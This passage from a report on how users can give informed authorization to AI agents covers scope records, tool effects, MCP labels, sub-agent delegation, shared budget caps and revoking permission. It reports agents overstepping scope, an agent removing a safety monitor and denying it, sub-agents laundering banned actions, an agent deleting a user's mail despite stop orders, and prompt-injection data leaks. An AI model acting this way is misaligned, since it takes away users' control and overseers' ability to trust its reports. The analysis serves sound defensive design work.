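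Mowshowitz regrets the move, but he also reports the opposite view from Opus, an Anthropic model, that the change makes no practical difference given what users could already do. There are good arguments for this view. Under the 2025 rules, users already helped decide which side effects were acceptable, because side effects were part of the scope. A programmer who tells an agent to wipe a folder of test data without a backup is making a reasonable choice about her own files, and a rule she could never override would get in her way. OpenAI has long preferred to have few root-level rules so that users keep control.

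One argument against allowing overrides is that side effects can fall on people who have no say, such as the recipients of a mass email. Under the 2025 rule, the agent was also supposed to avoid disrupting non-users. A developer can also override a user-level default, and the user may never see the instruction. Even when users override the default themselves, they may not understand what they are authorizing. Someone who types "stop worrying about side effects and get it done" probably wants fewer questions, and may not realize that they could lose backups too.

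The move probably matters little to a person who gives instructions directly and knows the files or accounts involved. It matters more in products where a developer gives the model instructions that the user can't see. OpenAI could address much of the objection by requiring that users be told when a developer has switched the default off.

### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It relies less on fixed procedures than the Model Spec does, and mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants. Anthropic asks Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within what it has been asked and authorized to do and responsibly handling any access it receives. The constitution has no counterpart to OpenAI's scope record or shutdown timer.

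Under the constitution, Claude should share relevant information by default and be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. Much of this reaches users after the work is done, which is too late to inform their original permission, but it helps them repair damage and decide what to permit next time.

Anthropic says that a long task can stall for hours if the agent stops to wait for an answer, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues with other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. Claude should take special care before a potentially destructive action, because that is when pausing is most likely to be worth the delay.

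Under Anthropic's 2025 framework for safe and trustworthy agents, an agent that finds a company overspending on software should get a person's approval before it cancels subscriptions. The framework also gives the example of an agent asked to organize someone's files, which might delete apparent duplicates and rearrange every folder, far more than the user had in mind. Anthropic wants agents to show their reasoning as they work, but notes that too much detail can overwhelm people and too little can leave them uninformed.

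OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules overlap heavily, and OpenAI also wants agents to pause at times during the work. But OpenAI's 2025 rules put more of the agreement at the start, while Anthropic's put more of it just before the risky step. Asking at the start protects users who will be asleep or in a meeting when a problem comes up, and it lets them refuse before they have invested anything. However, the agent may not yet know what to ask about, as with the flagged hotel charge in Anthropic's expenses example. A question asked just before the risky step concerns one actual document, so the user can answer it without imagining a whole class of future actions.

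It makes sense for the office manager to use both. She can set the $5,000 limit and the rule about old records in advance, but she can't judge whether a supplier has really changed its bank account until the invoice arrives.

### Whether agents keep to the scope

Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before the October revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. One incident is weak evidence of how often agents overstep, but the denial is troubling even if such incidents are rare, because users learn much of what they know about an agent's work from the agent's own reports.

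Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon found overreach in 19.2% of test runs, which is still the best available figure for its frequency. They measured overreach against the user's instruction. OpenAI's standard, the Model Spec, is stricter in one respect. If a user asked an agent to delete promotional emails in bulk and it did so without showing the user anything first, the agent would be within its authority by the researchers' definition, but OpenAI would class the run as a violation. The rate on the same tasks could therefore be higher under the Model Spec.

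An agent that followed the rule about side effects well should hold back more when overstepping would do damage. The study's matched pairs of tasks showed little sign of this, since the agents overstepped about as often when doing so caused direct harm as when it did not.

The study measured overstepping against an instruction, so it doesn't show whether agents overstep less often once they have agreed to an explicit scope like the one for London. Researchers could test this by running the same tasks with and without a written scope, and with and without software that enforces it. A negotiated scope might help by removing ambiguity, but it would do less to stop an agent that understands a limit and crosses it anyway.

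Software can stop such an agent, but probably not at every limit. If the travel account refuses any charge that would take the total above $4,000, the agent can't exceed the budget even when the model makes a mistake. The preference for non-stop flights would probably exist only as text, and the user could read the ticket to find out whether the agent had ignored it.

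## Why does a list of tools not tell users what an agent can do?

The first field in OpenAI's scope record lists the allowed tools, and such a list is also the easiest thing for a company to show a user. For the inbox assistant, the list would be mail, calendar and web browser. That list is accurate, but a user could remember all of it and still not realize that the assistant can pay bills with the card saved in the browser.

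### From a tool's name to its effects

Some tools do only one thing. A currency converter returns a number, so users can learn most of what they need to know from its name. A command line runs whatever command the model writes, so it can delete a folder, install a program or copy files to another computer. A browser is nearly as general, since an agent can use it to do almost anything a person can do on a website. An agent with ten narrow tools may well be able to do less than an agent with only a command line.

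Two narrow tools can also do things together that neither could do alone. Suppose one tool reads mail and another opens web pages. A web address can carry private data, like the Social Security number in OpenAI's tax-credit example, so the agent can copy a sentence from an email, add it to the end of an address and open the page. Whoever runs the website then has the sentence, although the agent used only tools that appear to be for reading. The agent might do this by mistake, or because a stranger hid an instruction in an email or on a web page.

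A tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data to anyone who controls some of the content it reads. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs called servers, and users often combine tools from several servers. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post applies Willison's idea to a tool called `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

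Combinations of tool calls can also go wrong without an attacker. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Each booking succeeds and is within the budget, but together they exceed it by €100. The agent cancels the hotel, leaving the user with a non-refundable flight.

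A tool's effects also depend on the accounts and credentials it uses. An email sent from the address of a company's finance director has different consequences from the same email sent from a private address. An MCP server on the user's own computer typically runs with all of the user's file permissions, and *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that the approval prompt does not restrict a tool to particular folders. Someone who connects a tool for reading meeting notes may therefore have given its program access to their tax returns without realizing it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, mentions email summarizers that can also send and delete messages. Users can't learn from the name "summarizer" that the account allows these actions.

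Finally, tools can change after the user has agreed to them. The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows the set of tools to change. Servers that support change notices "SHOULD" send one, but it goes to the app, and the specification only recommends that apps make clear which tools the model can use. Permissions also tend to accumulate. *MCP-38* describes servers that request more access as they gain features and keep that access when they drop features. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* can catch some changes by comparing tool definitions with a saved baseline, and it grades the differences by severity. But this comparison can't detect that a developer has rewritten the program behind an unchanged definition.

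### Twelve tools and ten steps

Even if every tool were narrow and never changed, nobody could go through everything an agent might do with them. Suppose an agent has 12 tools and takes 10 steps, using one tool at each step. It has 12 choices at the first step, 12 at the second, and so on, which gives

12^10 = 61,917,364,224

possible orderings, or about 62 billion. A user who checked one per second would need almost 2,000 years. This is before the agent has chosen any arguments, which are the details it passes to a tool, such as the recipient and text of an email. With only ten possible arguments for each tool, the number rises to about 600 billion billion.

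Most of these orderings are pointless, such as looking up the same date ten times in a row. But even if only one in a million made sense, about 62,000 would remain.

A description of the kinds of effect an agent can have is far shorter. If only two of the 12 tools can spend money, removing them leaves 10 billion possible orderings, none of which includes a purchase. An enforced spending limit of $50 holds in all 62 billion orderings, and the user can understand it without imagining any of them. So users have to understand an agent by its kinds of effect and its limits, which are the subjects of the first two questions in the working test.

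Describing a tool's effects works less well when the tool is general. A command line can have nearly every kind of effect, so users would learn little from a description of them all. They depend almost entirely on limits instead, such as a sandbox that keeps the command line inside one folder.

### What users see today

Account-connection screens come closer to describing an agent's effects than any other information users currently get. They list permissions, such as reading or sending mail, rather than program names. Michael and Roesner found that Claude then lets users set each Gmail permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Users can therefore block an effect, such as sending mail, but none of the settings limits whom the agent may write to or how often.

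The screens can also mislead users. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asks for permission to delete files in a folder. Michael and Roesner found that, contrary to the warning on the screen, the agent could still delete files in an old task if the user started a new task and then reopened the old one. They also cite Zhang and Wang, who surveyed 18 web agents and found that the authorizations that took effect were broader than those users had selected.

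Apps may also show a description of each connected tool. The tool's developer writes it, and the model relies on it to choose between tools. A description can be good enough for that purpose and still omit most of what a user would want to know. Of the 1,856 MCP tools in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), 65% had descriptions that covered only their basic function, and 7% had descriptions that mentioned security.

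Some descriptions are also false. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an AI model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the tools' code. The model checked separately for agreement and disagreement, then resolved any conflict in a further pass. This method was about 97% accurate on 400 real examples with known answers. It found mismatches in 9.93% of all the tools and on 35% of the servers. One tool was described as converting "local" PDF files but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's explicit approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it placed the order without asking.

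Many of the mismatches are fairly harmless to a user's authorization. The most common kind was a tool that did less than its description promised. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the mismatches and affected about one tool in forty. A user with 12 randomly chosen tools would have about a one in four chance of having at least one with an undeclared side effect. The real chance may be lower, because mismatches cluster in a small share of servers and people often take several tools from the same server.

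### The labels on MCP tools

MCP also has four standard labels that indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. The defaults are cautious, so an app should assume that a tool without labels can make destructive changes.

The people who write a server also write its labels, and nobody has to check them. "An untrusted server can lie," according to the blog post. Under the specification, apps must treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. The developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, extends the warning even to a tool's display title. The labels are more useful to a company that runs its own servers and knows who wrote them than to someone who installs a server from the internet.

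Many tools also have no labels. On July 27, 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools and found that 26.0% had none. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labeled all of them. Among the rest, 47.2% had no labels. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labeled as destructive, which seems too low. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, went through every tool in 40 code repositories and classed 319 of 1,519 (21%) as destructive. The samples differ, and Yao and colleagues use a broader definition that includes sending messages and moving money, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

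MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could honestly label an email tool non-destructive even though nobody can unsend the email. Trofimov and Novikov note that none of the four labels tells users whether an effect can be undone, which is the fourth question of the working test.

Users rarely benefit from the labels. When the blog post appeared in March 2026, no MCP app showed them in its approval prompts. An app could still use them behind the scenes to decide when to ask, but Yao and colleagues found that labeling a tool destructive made no difference in 39 of 41 open-source apps and developer toolkits. Some of the 39 ask before every call, and most never ask by default. Yao and colleagues also estimate that 90% of destructive tools come from servers that don't ask for confirmation themselves. The 41 don't include closed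 products such as Claude Code, so the figures may not apply to the agents most people use. An MCP interest group is considering better labels, including ones that could change while the agent is running.

### The transparency paradox

Telling users more tends to fail, for reasons Helen Nissenbaum (2011) explained in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*. She was writing about websites that track their visitors. A notice that covers every flow of data, with all the conditions and exceptions, is so long that people are unlikely to read it, let alone understand it. A short notice in plain language is easy to read but omits details that would affect people's choices, such as which companies receive the data and what they do with it. She called this the transparency paradox. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, described the same dilemma in a statement that appears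 in Fox Rothschild's *EU Data Protection Supervisor Weighs In on Privacy Policies* (2019).

Most people accept that patients consent to surgery without grasping all the details. Nissenbaum answers this objection by arguing that patients sign because they trust the doctor's training, the licensing boards and the oversight by other doctors, and that the consent form would not be enough without that trust. Website visitors have only the agreement to rely on. Users of agents are closer to these visitors than to patients, since anyone can publish an MCP server and nobody has to check its descriptions or labels.

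Another reply is to use layered notices, in which a short first page with standard headings leads to the full text, much as O'Neill proposes for patients. European privacy regulators have supported the idea, and Microsoft and IBM had adopted it by 2005. The full text remains available to anyone who needs it, such as a journalist or a security researcher. Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* is among the works that defend keeping it.

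In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested layered notices on 749 internet users in 2008. Each participant read one company's policy in one format and answered questions about it. Of those who read a layered policy, 78% correctly answered whether the site used cookies, compared with 91% across all formats. One company's short page mentioned that readers could turn off cookies in their browser, but never stated that the site used them. With that version, 69% answered correctly, compared with 86% with the full policy. The full text was one click away, but few people seem to have opened it.

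The study is old and looked at privacy policies rather than agents, but its participants had a specific question to answer, which gave them more reason to click than most users have. Layers probably help people who already know what they are looking for. Everyone else relies on the first page, so someone still has to decide which facts belong there.

That decision may be easier for agents than for websites, because an agent has only a few kinds of effect. Nissenbaum also allows for rare exceptions to the paradox, such as a site that shares personal information with no one and destroys it after each session. That practice is simple enough to describe completely in one sentence, and so is the rule that an agent can't spend money. Strict limits can therefore make a notice easier to understand than better writing can, because they leave less to explain.

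### The inbox assistant's tools, rewritten

The table below states what effects the assistant can have and what limits apply, instead of just listing "mail, calendar, web browser". It uses the same settings as before and assumes that the assistant can read the calendar but not change it.

| Effect | What the assistant can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read all your mail and your calendar, and open websites | None |
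| Send email | Write to anyone from your address | It asks you first |
| Share information | Pass anything it has read to a website | None |
| Remove | File messages or move them to the trash | It doesn't ask, but it can't erase messages at once |
| Spend | Pay with the card saved in the browser | None |
| Stop | You can end the session and disconnect your mail | This doesn't undo payments or recall information already sent |

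The table's main advantage over the tool list is that it shows the assistant can spend money without asking and can pass on private information without sending an email. A user who chose to approve every outgoing email may have thought this kept their mail private, but the third row shows that it doesn't.

The table might also prompt a user who sees "None" beside spending to remove the card from the browser. The entry should then read "No saved card" rather than "Can't spend", because the assistant might still find card details in an old email.

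The table also stays accurate through many changes to the tools. Adding a better mail search wouldn't affect any row, but adding a tool for bank transfers would make the spending row wrong, which gives the app a clear reason to tell the user. An app that announced every new or changed tool would interrupt people far more often, mostly about things that don't matter to them.

One drawback of the table is that it omits the tools' names. If a newspaper reports that a certain mail connector leaks passwords, the user can't tell from the table whether the assistant uses it. A link to the full list would fix this, since a user who has read the story knows which name to look for.

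The table's accuracy is harder to guarantee because software can print a list of tools automatically, but someone has to work out what the tools can do, alone and together. If that person relies on developers' descriptions and labels, the table will repeat their mistakes. It is safer to start from limits that other software enforces. For example, the mail provider blocks the assistant from erasing messages immediately, so that entry is correct even if the description of the mail tool is wrong.

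The table also doesn't show how likely each action is. Filing a newsletter is routine for this assistant and paying a stranger would be bizarre, but the table lists both as things it can do. The warning about sharing information would apply to nearly every agent that has both a mailbox and a browser, and people who saw it on every product might soon stop reading it. Adding probabilities would help, but companies would first have to measure how often their agents take each action in ordinary use.

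## What must users know about sub-agents?

The agent booking the London trip could do all the work itself, or it could start one sub-agent each for the flights, the hotel, the airport transfers and transport in the city. The user types one request and agrees to one list either way, but with sub-agents, five agents act on that agreement, and four of them may never have received it.

### How a lead agent divides the work

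A lead agent calls a sub-agent much as it calls any other tool. It picks a part of the task that can stand alone and decides what the sub-agent needs. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates sub-agents during a task, the lead agent chooses the instructions, background information, tools and model for each one. Each sub-agent then runs its own loop and sends back a result, and the lead agent merges the results into an answer.

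The instructions a sub-agent receives matter most for authorization. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a sub-agent in Claude Code normally starts without the user's conversation or the files Claude has already read. It gets a task message from Claude, its own standing instructions and usually the project's instruction files. The guide to Hermes, Nous Research's agent, has the heading "Subagents Know Nothing". So a limit the user typed usually reaches the sub-agent only if the lead agent repeats it. *SemaClaw* (2026) notes that this makes delegation flexible but reliant on the lead agent's wording instead of a fixed format that software could check. Claude Code can avoid the problem with a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation.

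By default, sub-agents in Claude Code also inherit most of the lead agent's tools. Unless they are forks, however, they lose the tool for asking the user a question. The hotel sub-agent could therefore request permission to book a room, but it couldn't ask whether the user would prefer a cheaper room farther away.

Sub-agents can also leave out information when they report back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes a lead agent that sent a sub-agent to the World Bank's website for figures on GDP growth. The site's bot policy blocked the page, the sub-agent didn't report this, and the lead agent kept making requests that failed the same way. A sub-agent that reported "hotel booked" without mentioning a non-refundable deposit would leave both the lead agent and the user unaware of it.

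### What the user sees

Current coding agents show that they are delegating, but users have to look for the details. In Claude Code, a line in the conversation gives the sub-agent's name and a few words about its task, such as "Suggest code improvements". The user can open a transcript of its work. Sub-agents usually run in the background and can start others, up to three layers deep by default. In a terminal session, only the top layer's summary comes back. A finished sub-agent soon disappears from view, but according to Anthropic's changelog, users have been able to reopen it from a list since November 6, 2026.

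OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of May 2026, says that Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks, and allows one layer of sub-agents by default. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, reports that a June version added a "proactive" mode in which Codex may start them without being asked. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from OpenClaw, gives OpenClaw's default as five layers. Users who switch products may therefore misjudge how far their agent can delegate.

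Both Codex and Claude Code show which sub-agent an approval prompt comes from, and Codex users can open that sub-agent's thread before they answer. In Claude Code, an answer that lasts beyond a single call applies to the whole session, so a user who thinks they are giving standing permission to one sub-agent is also giving it to the lead agent and the other sub-agents.

### Limits that disappear in the hand-off

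*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models build other agents, found that in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent had a required detail but never passed it to the sub-agent that wrote the code. Most of these builds were on a compliance review task, where they scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the other builds on that task. The true rate may be higher, because the paper counted it as the sub-agent's failure when a detail arrived only after the sub-agent had written the code.

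The missing details were names of data fields, and a lead agent may be less likely to leave out a spending limit. But the lead agents already had instructions to include relevant context, so a general reminder is not enough.

A lead agent can also pass on a limit in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes hand-offs that turn an instruction to stop into a caveat, a named person's duty into an optional check, or a past approval into a current one. Suppose the office manager says not to pay any invoice with a new account number until she has confirmed it. If the lead agent tells its sub-agent to "watch for changed account numbers", the sub-agent could notice the change, mention it in its report and pay anyway.

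Agents can invent permissions when they hand off work. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied summaries that agents wrote for the next instance of themselves. With two open-weight models, 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries stated an authorization that the record didn't support, and 1.2% and 2.4% stated an unsupported restriction. The true rates may be higher, because AI readers checked only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged. An invented authorization can lead to a purchase nobody approved, while an invented restriction mostly wastes time.

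Clearer wording helps. When Chu replaced the vague instruction "Some actions need approval" with one explaining where such requirements come from, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% in the development tests. It is safer, though, to enforce important limits through settings. A rule in Claude Code's settings that blocks a command applies to the lead agent and every sub-agent, even if the task message doesn't mention it.

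### Sub-agents with more tools than they need

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a sub-agent that only has to summarize a document should not inherit the power to change it. But inheritance is a common default. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, agents pass on their tools and permissions unless a configuration file overrides this.

Giving a sub-agent the same tools as the lead agent can add risk, even though the user has already accepted what those tools can do. The hotel sub-agent will read reviews written by strangers, and one of them could contain hidden instructions. Such an attack could cost the user money if the sub-agent can also make payments, but would at worst lead to a bad recommendation if it can only search.

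Removing a sub-agent's editing tools doesn't stop it from changing files if it can still use the command line. One of Anthropic's examples, a "read-only" code reviewer, is set up this way. The user's permission settings may still block such changes, but those settings can be loose. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that when the lead agent runs in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, all its sub-agents do too, and that they may be less constrained in their behavior than the lead agent.

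A sub-agent may also have powers that the lead agent lacks. Claude Code lets developers connect a sub-agent to outside tools that are unavailable in the main conversation. *SARC* (2026) uses the term "constraint laundering" for cases in which an agent that is banned from an action passes the work to an agent that isn't. For example, a user might block the lead agent from sending email, but a sub-agent with its own mail login could still send it. A description of the lead agent's own tools would then leave out some of what it can do through the sub-agent.

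### When another company's agent does the work

The hotel sub-agent might contact the hotel chain's booking agent. That agent runs on the chain's computers, where the user's settings don't apply.

Jenkins and colleagues warn that without a clearly defined scope, consent can spread indefinitely and draw people into dealings with parties they never meant to authorize. Even harmless-looking details can reveal a lot. In one of their examples, a pet-care assistant's delivery schedule shows when a home is empty, and the London booking would show the same for March 15–18. They also note that another company may hold the logs needed to reconstruct what happened, so a user who complains about a booking might have to ask the hotel for the evidence.

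### Does a $4,000 cap still mean $4,000?

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec requires sub-agents to work under the same scope as the lead agent. Suppose the lead agent copies the scope record for the London trip, including its maximum cost of $4,000, to each of four sub-agents, and each sub-agent counts only its own spending. Together they may spend

4 × $4,000 = $16,000

without any of them breaking its limit. If each then started four more in the same way, there would be 20 sub-agents with permission to spend $80,000.

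The lead agent could instead divide the cap among the sub-agents or have them all draw on one shared cap. The table compares these options for a $3,500 trip, with $1,600 for flights, $1,500 for the hotel, $250 for transfers and $150 for local transport.

| How the cap is passed on | Most the four can spend | What happens to the $3,500 trip |
|---|---|---|
| Copied to each | $16,000 | It goes through, but so would a $15,000 trip |
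| Divided equally, $1,000 each | $4,000 | The flights and the hotel are over their limits |
| Shared by all | $4,000 | It goes through, with $500 left |

A shared cap also needs a safeguard against simultaneous purchases. If two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, each may find $4,000 available, and together they may spend more than that. The agent in Trofimov and Novikov's example overspent its €1,500 this way. Software can prevent this by setting the money aside before each purchase.

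"The same scope" could mean that every sub-agent gets an identical copy or that all of them share one scope. The user agreed to $4,000 for the whole trip, so only the second reading fits. If each sub-agent got its own copy, a lead agent could raise its own limit by starting more of them. Under the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, models should not get around a restriction by delegating.

Limits on single actions, such as a rule against paying unknown suppliers, work well when each sub-agent has its own copy. Limits on totals, such as the number of emails sent or of companies that receive the user's phone number, have to be shared among the sub-agents. A time limit is safe to copy if it is a fixed deadline, such as noon on Friday, but if a 24-hour limit restarts with each new sub-agent, the work could continue for days.

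Some developers already apply a single spending cap to an agent and its sub-agents. Docker's *Budget* explains that agents under the same named budget draw on "one shared pot", because otherwise a run could multiply its allowance by starting more sub-agents. ZeroClaw Labs has sub-agents inherit the lead agent's spending tracker for the same reason. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes one budget for all the agents in a session. But when a company's deployment starts many sessions, each session gets its own cap, so ten sessions capped at $20 each could cost about $200. Spending can also slightly exceed the cap, because a request already in progress is allowed to finish.

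These budgets cover model use and related running costs, not airline tickets. For purchases, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends enforcing spending limits at the booking service that stores the card. All four London sub-agents pay through the same travel account, so one limit at that service would apply to all of them.

### Permissions that can only shrink

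Several proposals would have software check each hand-off to a sub-agent. Under all of them, an agent may pass on narrower permissions than its own but never wider ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that an agent should pass on only the permissions the subtask requires, such as permission to read certain rows of a database.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that this rule protects the user through any number of hand-offs. Call the user's original permission G0, and the permissions after one, two and three hand-offs G1, G2 and G3. Write G1 ≤ G0 if G1 allows nothing that G0 forbids and keeps all of its conditions. If every hand-off follows the rule and software verifies this before the agent acts, then

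G3 ≤ G2 ≤ G1 ≤ G0

and the last agent can't do anything the user didn't permit.

The rule doesn't solve the budget problem, however. A copied cap of $4,000 is no higher than the original, so all four copies pass the check. Limiting the total also requires a shared count of what the agents have spent. The rule also doesn't help if the user's original permission was too broad.

It can also be hard to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that the difficulty depends on what the permissions cover. Software can easily compare $500 with $4,000, but it may be hard to program it to determine whether "a quiet hotel" is narrower than "a hotel near Canary Wharf".

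For these checks to work across companies, the hotel's website has to know who granted the permission. South and colleagues propose a digital record that identifies the agent and the user, lists what the agent may do, and carries a cryptographic signature so that others can detect changes. It would extend OAuth 2.0, a standard for letting one app use an account at another. The website could then confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent and see who authorized it to do what. Agents could also check each other. Without such checks, in one of the paper's examples, an impostor could pose as a hospital's agent and submit false claims to an insurer's agent.

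In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent in a chain signs the permission it passes on. Before an agent acts, software works back from the last agent to the original permission, checking that every signature is valid, that each permission is narrower than the one before it, and that no one has withdrawn any of them. This need not be slow, since *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a similar system in which checking took about 0.22 milliseconds per hand-off.

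A signed record shows what the user granted, but not whether they understood it. Nor does a record necessarily limit what agents can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an existing OAuth extension can record who is acting for whom without narrowing anyone's permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* surveys the proposals and finds that a few early sources share an intuition, but there is no settled consensus. Users shouldn't assume that today's products work as proposed.

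### Withdrawing permission from agents already at work

Suppose the user's meeting is canceled and they withdraw permission at 10:00, while all four sub-agents are working. The flight sub-agent bought the tickets at 9:58, the hotel chain's agent received the user's phone number at 9:59, and the transfer sub-agent is about to book a car.

A stop order has to reach the transfer sub-agent before it books. Under *AGENTCAP*, the sub-agent wouldn't need to receive the order, because the software checks for withdrawn permissions at every link in the chain and never relies on an earlier result. The booking at 10:01 would fail even though the permission had been valid at 9:55. But this protects the user only if the car company's website, or software between it and the sub-agent, makes the check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes automatically canceling permissions across a chain when an agent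 behaves suspiciously. Neither system can refund the tickets or delete the phone number from the hotel's records.

Stopping a sub-agent is easier within a single product, but users can still get it wrong. Pressing Escape at a sub-agent's approval prompt in Claude Code denies that one action and leaves the sub-agent running. To stop it, the user has to select it in the task list and press a different key. Claude can restart a sub-agent that Claude stopped, but if the user stopped it, Claude Code at first blocks Claude's messages to it. Codex gives each new sub-agent the user's current permission choices, so a user who tightens them later would be wise to stop any sub-agents already running.

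A good stop button would also show what had been stopped. With a message such as "Transfers stopped; no reply yet from the hotel's agent", the user would know whom to call.

### An internal detail or a material fact?

On one view, users don't need to know about sub-agents as long as the same scope binds them all. People who hire a builder rarely ask how many workers will come. If five agents together can do no more than one, the user's answers to the first three questions of the working test stay the same. Listing every sub-agent would also lengthen a notice that few people read. Sub-agents can even make the work safer. For example, a sub-agent that can't make payments can read untrusted websites for an agent that can.

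The opposing view is that sub-agents matter even when they stay within the scope, because they affect cost, data flow and the user's chance to intervene. Course slides from UT Austin put the cost of work with several agents at up to about 15 times that of a chat, although a single agent would also cost more than a chat. On the forum of Cursor, a coding tool, *Why are subagent calls draining my request quota?* reports that ordinary questions went from using about two requests to using between three and six. In another thread, *Parent agent overrides subagent model settings*, a user complained of losing an entire budget, and a reply confirmed a bug that let the lead agent override the user's choice of model. Two complaints can't show how common such surprises are, but the cost mattered to these users.

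Anthropic acknowledges that sub-agents raise new questions about how users can understand and steer work that they can no longer follow as a single thread. For example, a user watching one sub-agent book flights may not notice that another is about to book a hotel for the wrong week.

Companies can treat sub-agents as an internal detail when software enforces every important limit on all of them together and no data goes to another company. These conditions often aren't met, because limits may exist only as text instructions, each sub-agent may get its own copy of a cap, and sub-agents may have their own logins. Under the *Canterbury* standard, a reasonable person might well care that a company they had never heard of would receive their phone number, or that the work would cost five times as much, but probably not whether four or six sub-agents booked the trip. So companies should disclose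 what delegation changes for the user, but can leave out the number of sub-agents.

### Four facts to disclose

For the London trip, a notice could cover powers, outside parties, spending and stopping:

| Fact | What the notice could say |
|---|---|
| Powers | Sub-agents can search for travel and book it through your travel account. They can't send email. |
| Outside parties | The hotel chain's booking agent will receive your name, phone number and dates. |
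| Spending | All bookings together can't exceed $4,000. Running the agents may cost up to $6 more. |
| Stopping | "Stop" ends the work of all our agents. It doesn't cancel bookings or delete details the hotel already has. |

The company would have to make sure each statement is true. "All bookings together" requires a shared cap, and "can't send email" has to be true of sub-agents with their own logins. If the hotel sub-agent later needs to use a different company's agent, the user should get a new notice before any data goes to that agent. Starting a fifth sub-agent within the same limits wouldn't require a new notice. Programmers who want the names and transcripts could open them separately.

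The case for this notice rests on the reasoning above and on complaints like those from Cursor's users, so the notice needs a direct test. Researchers could show some participants the four facts, tell others only that the product "uses sub-agents", and tell the rest nothing about sub-agents. They could ask everyone how much the trip could cost, who would receive their phone number, and what would still happen after they pressed "Stop". If the first group answered no more accurately than the others, the notice would not be worth including.

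## Does an authorization stay informed over a long session?

Even if a user understood every line of the notice for the London trip when they read it, that understanding can become outdated. Over several hours of work, the agent gains access to new things, the user grants new permissions, and both may lose track of what they agreed to at the start.

### How permissions outgrow the request

An agent often needs new access as its plan changes. A user who lets Claude fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive has made a sensible decision about one document, but Claude may then be able to read the whole drive for the rest of the session. Jenkins and colleagues argue that oversight has to follow an agent's series of actions as circumstances change, not just the final output. They leave open how oversight should change when someone updates an agent, reconfigures it or connects it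 to new tools.

Users make few of the decisions about how an agent does its work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier attributed to users about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. An average prompt led to around ten actions, and some led to more than a hundred. So a user who can't say late in a session what the agent has access to may never have known, rather than forgotten.

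Standing permissions also accumulate, because a rule usually stays in force until someone removes it. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had pre-approved shell commands in June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python program, but leaves them in the settings file. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, which could be months after the user wrote and forgot them.

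### Summer Yue's inbox

Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported in Fortune magazine that an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails without her approval. The user, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one in February 2026. She had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

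The screenshots she posted, described by Willison (2026), show her typing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 while the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The smaller figure seems more likely, because the agent's notes in the screenshots mention clearing out mail from before February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep.

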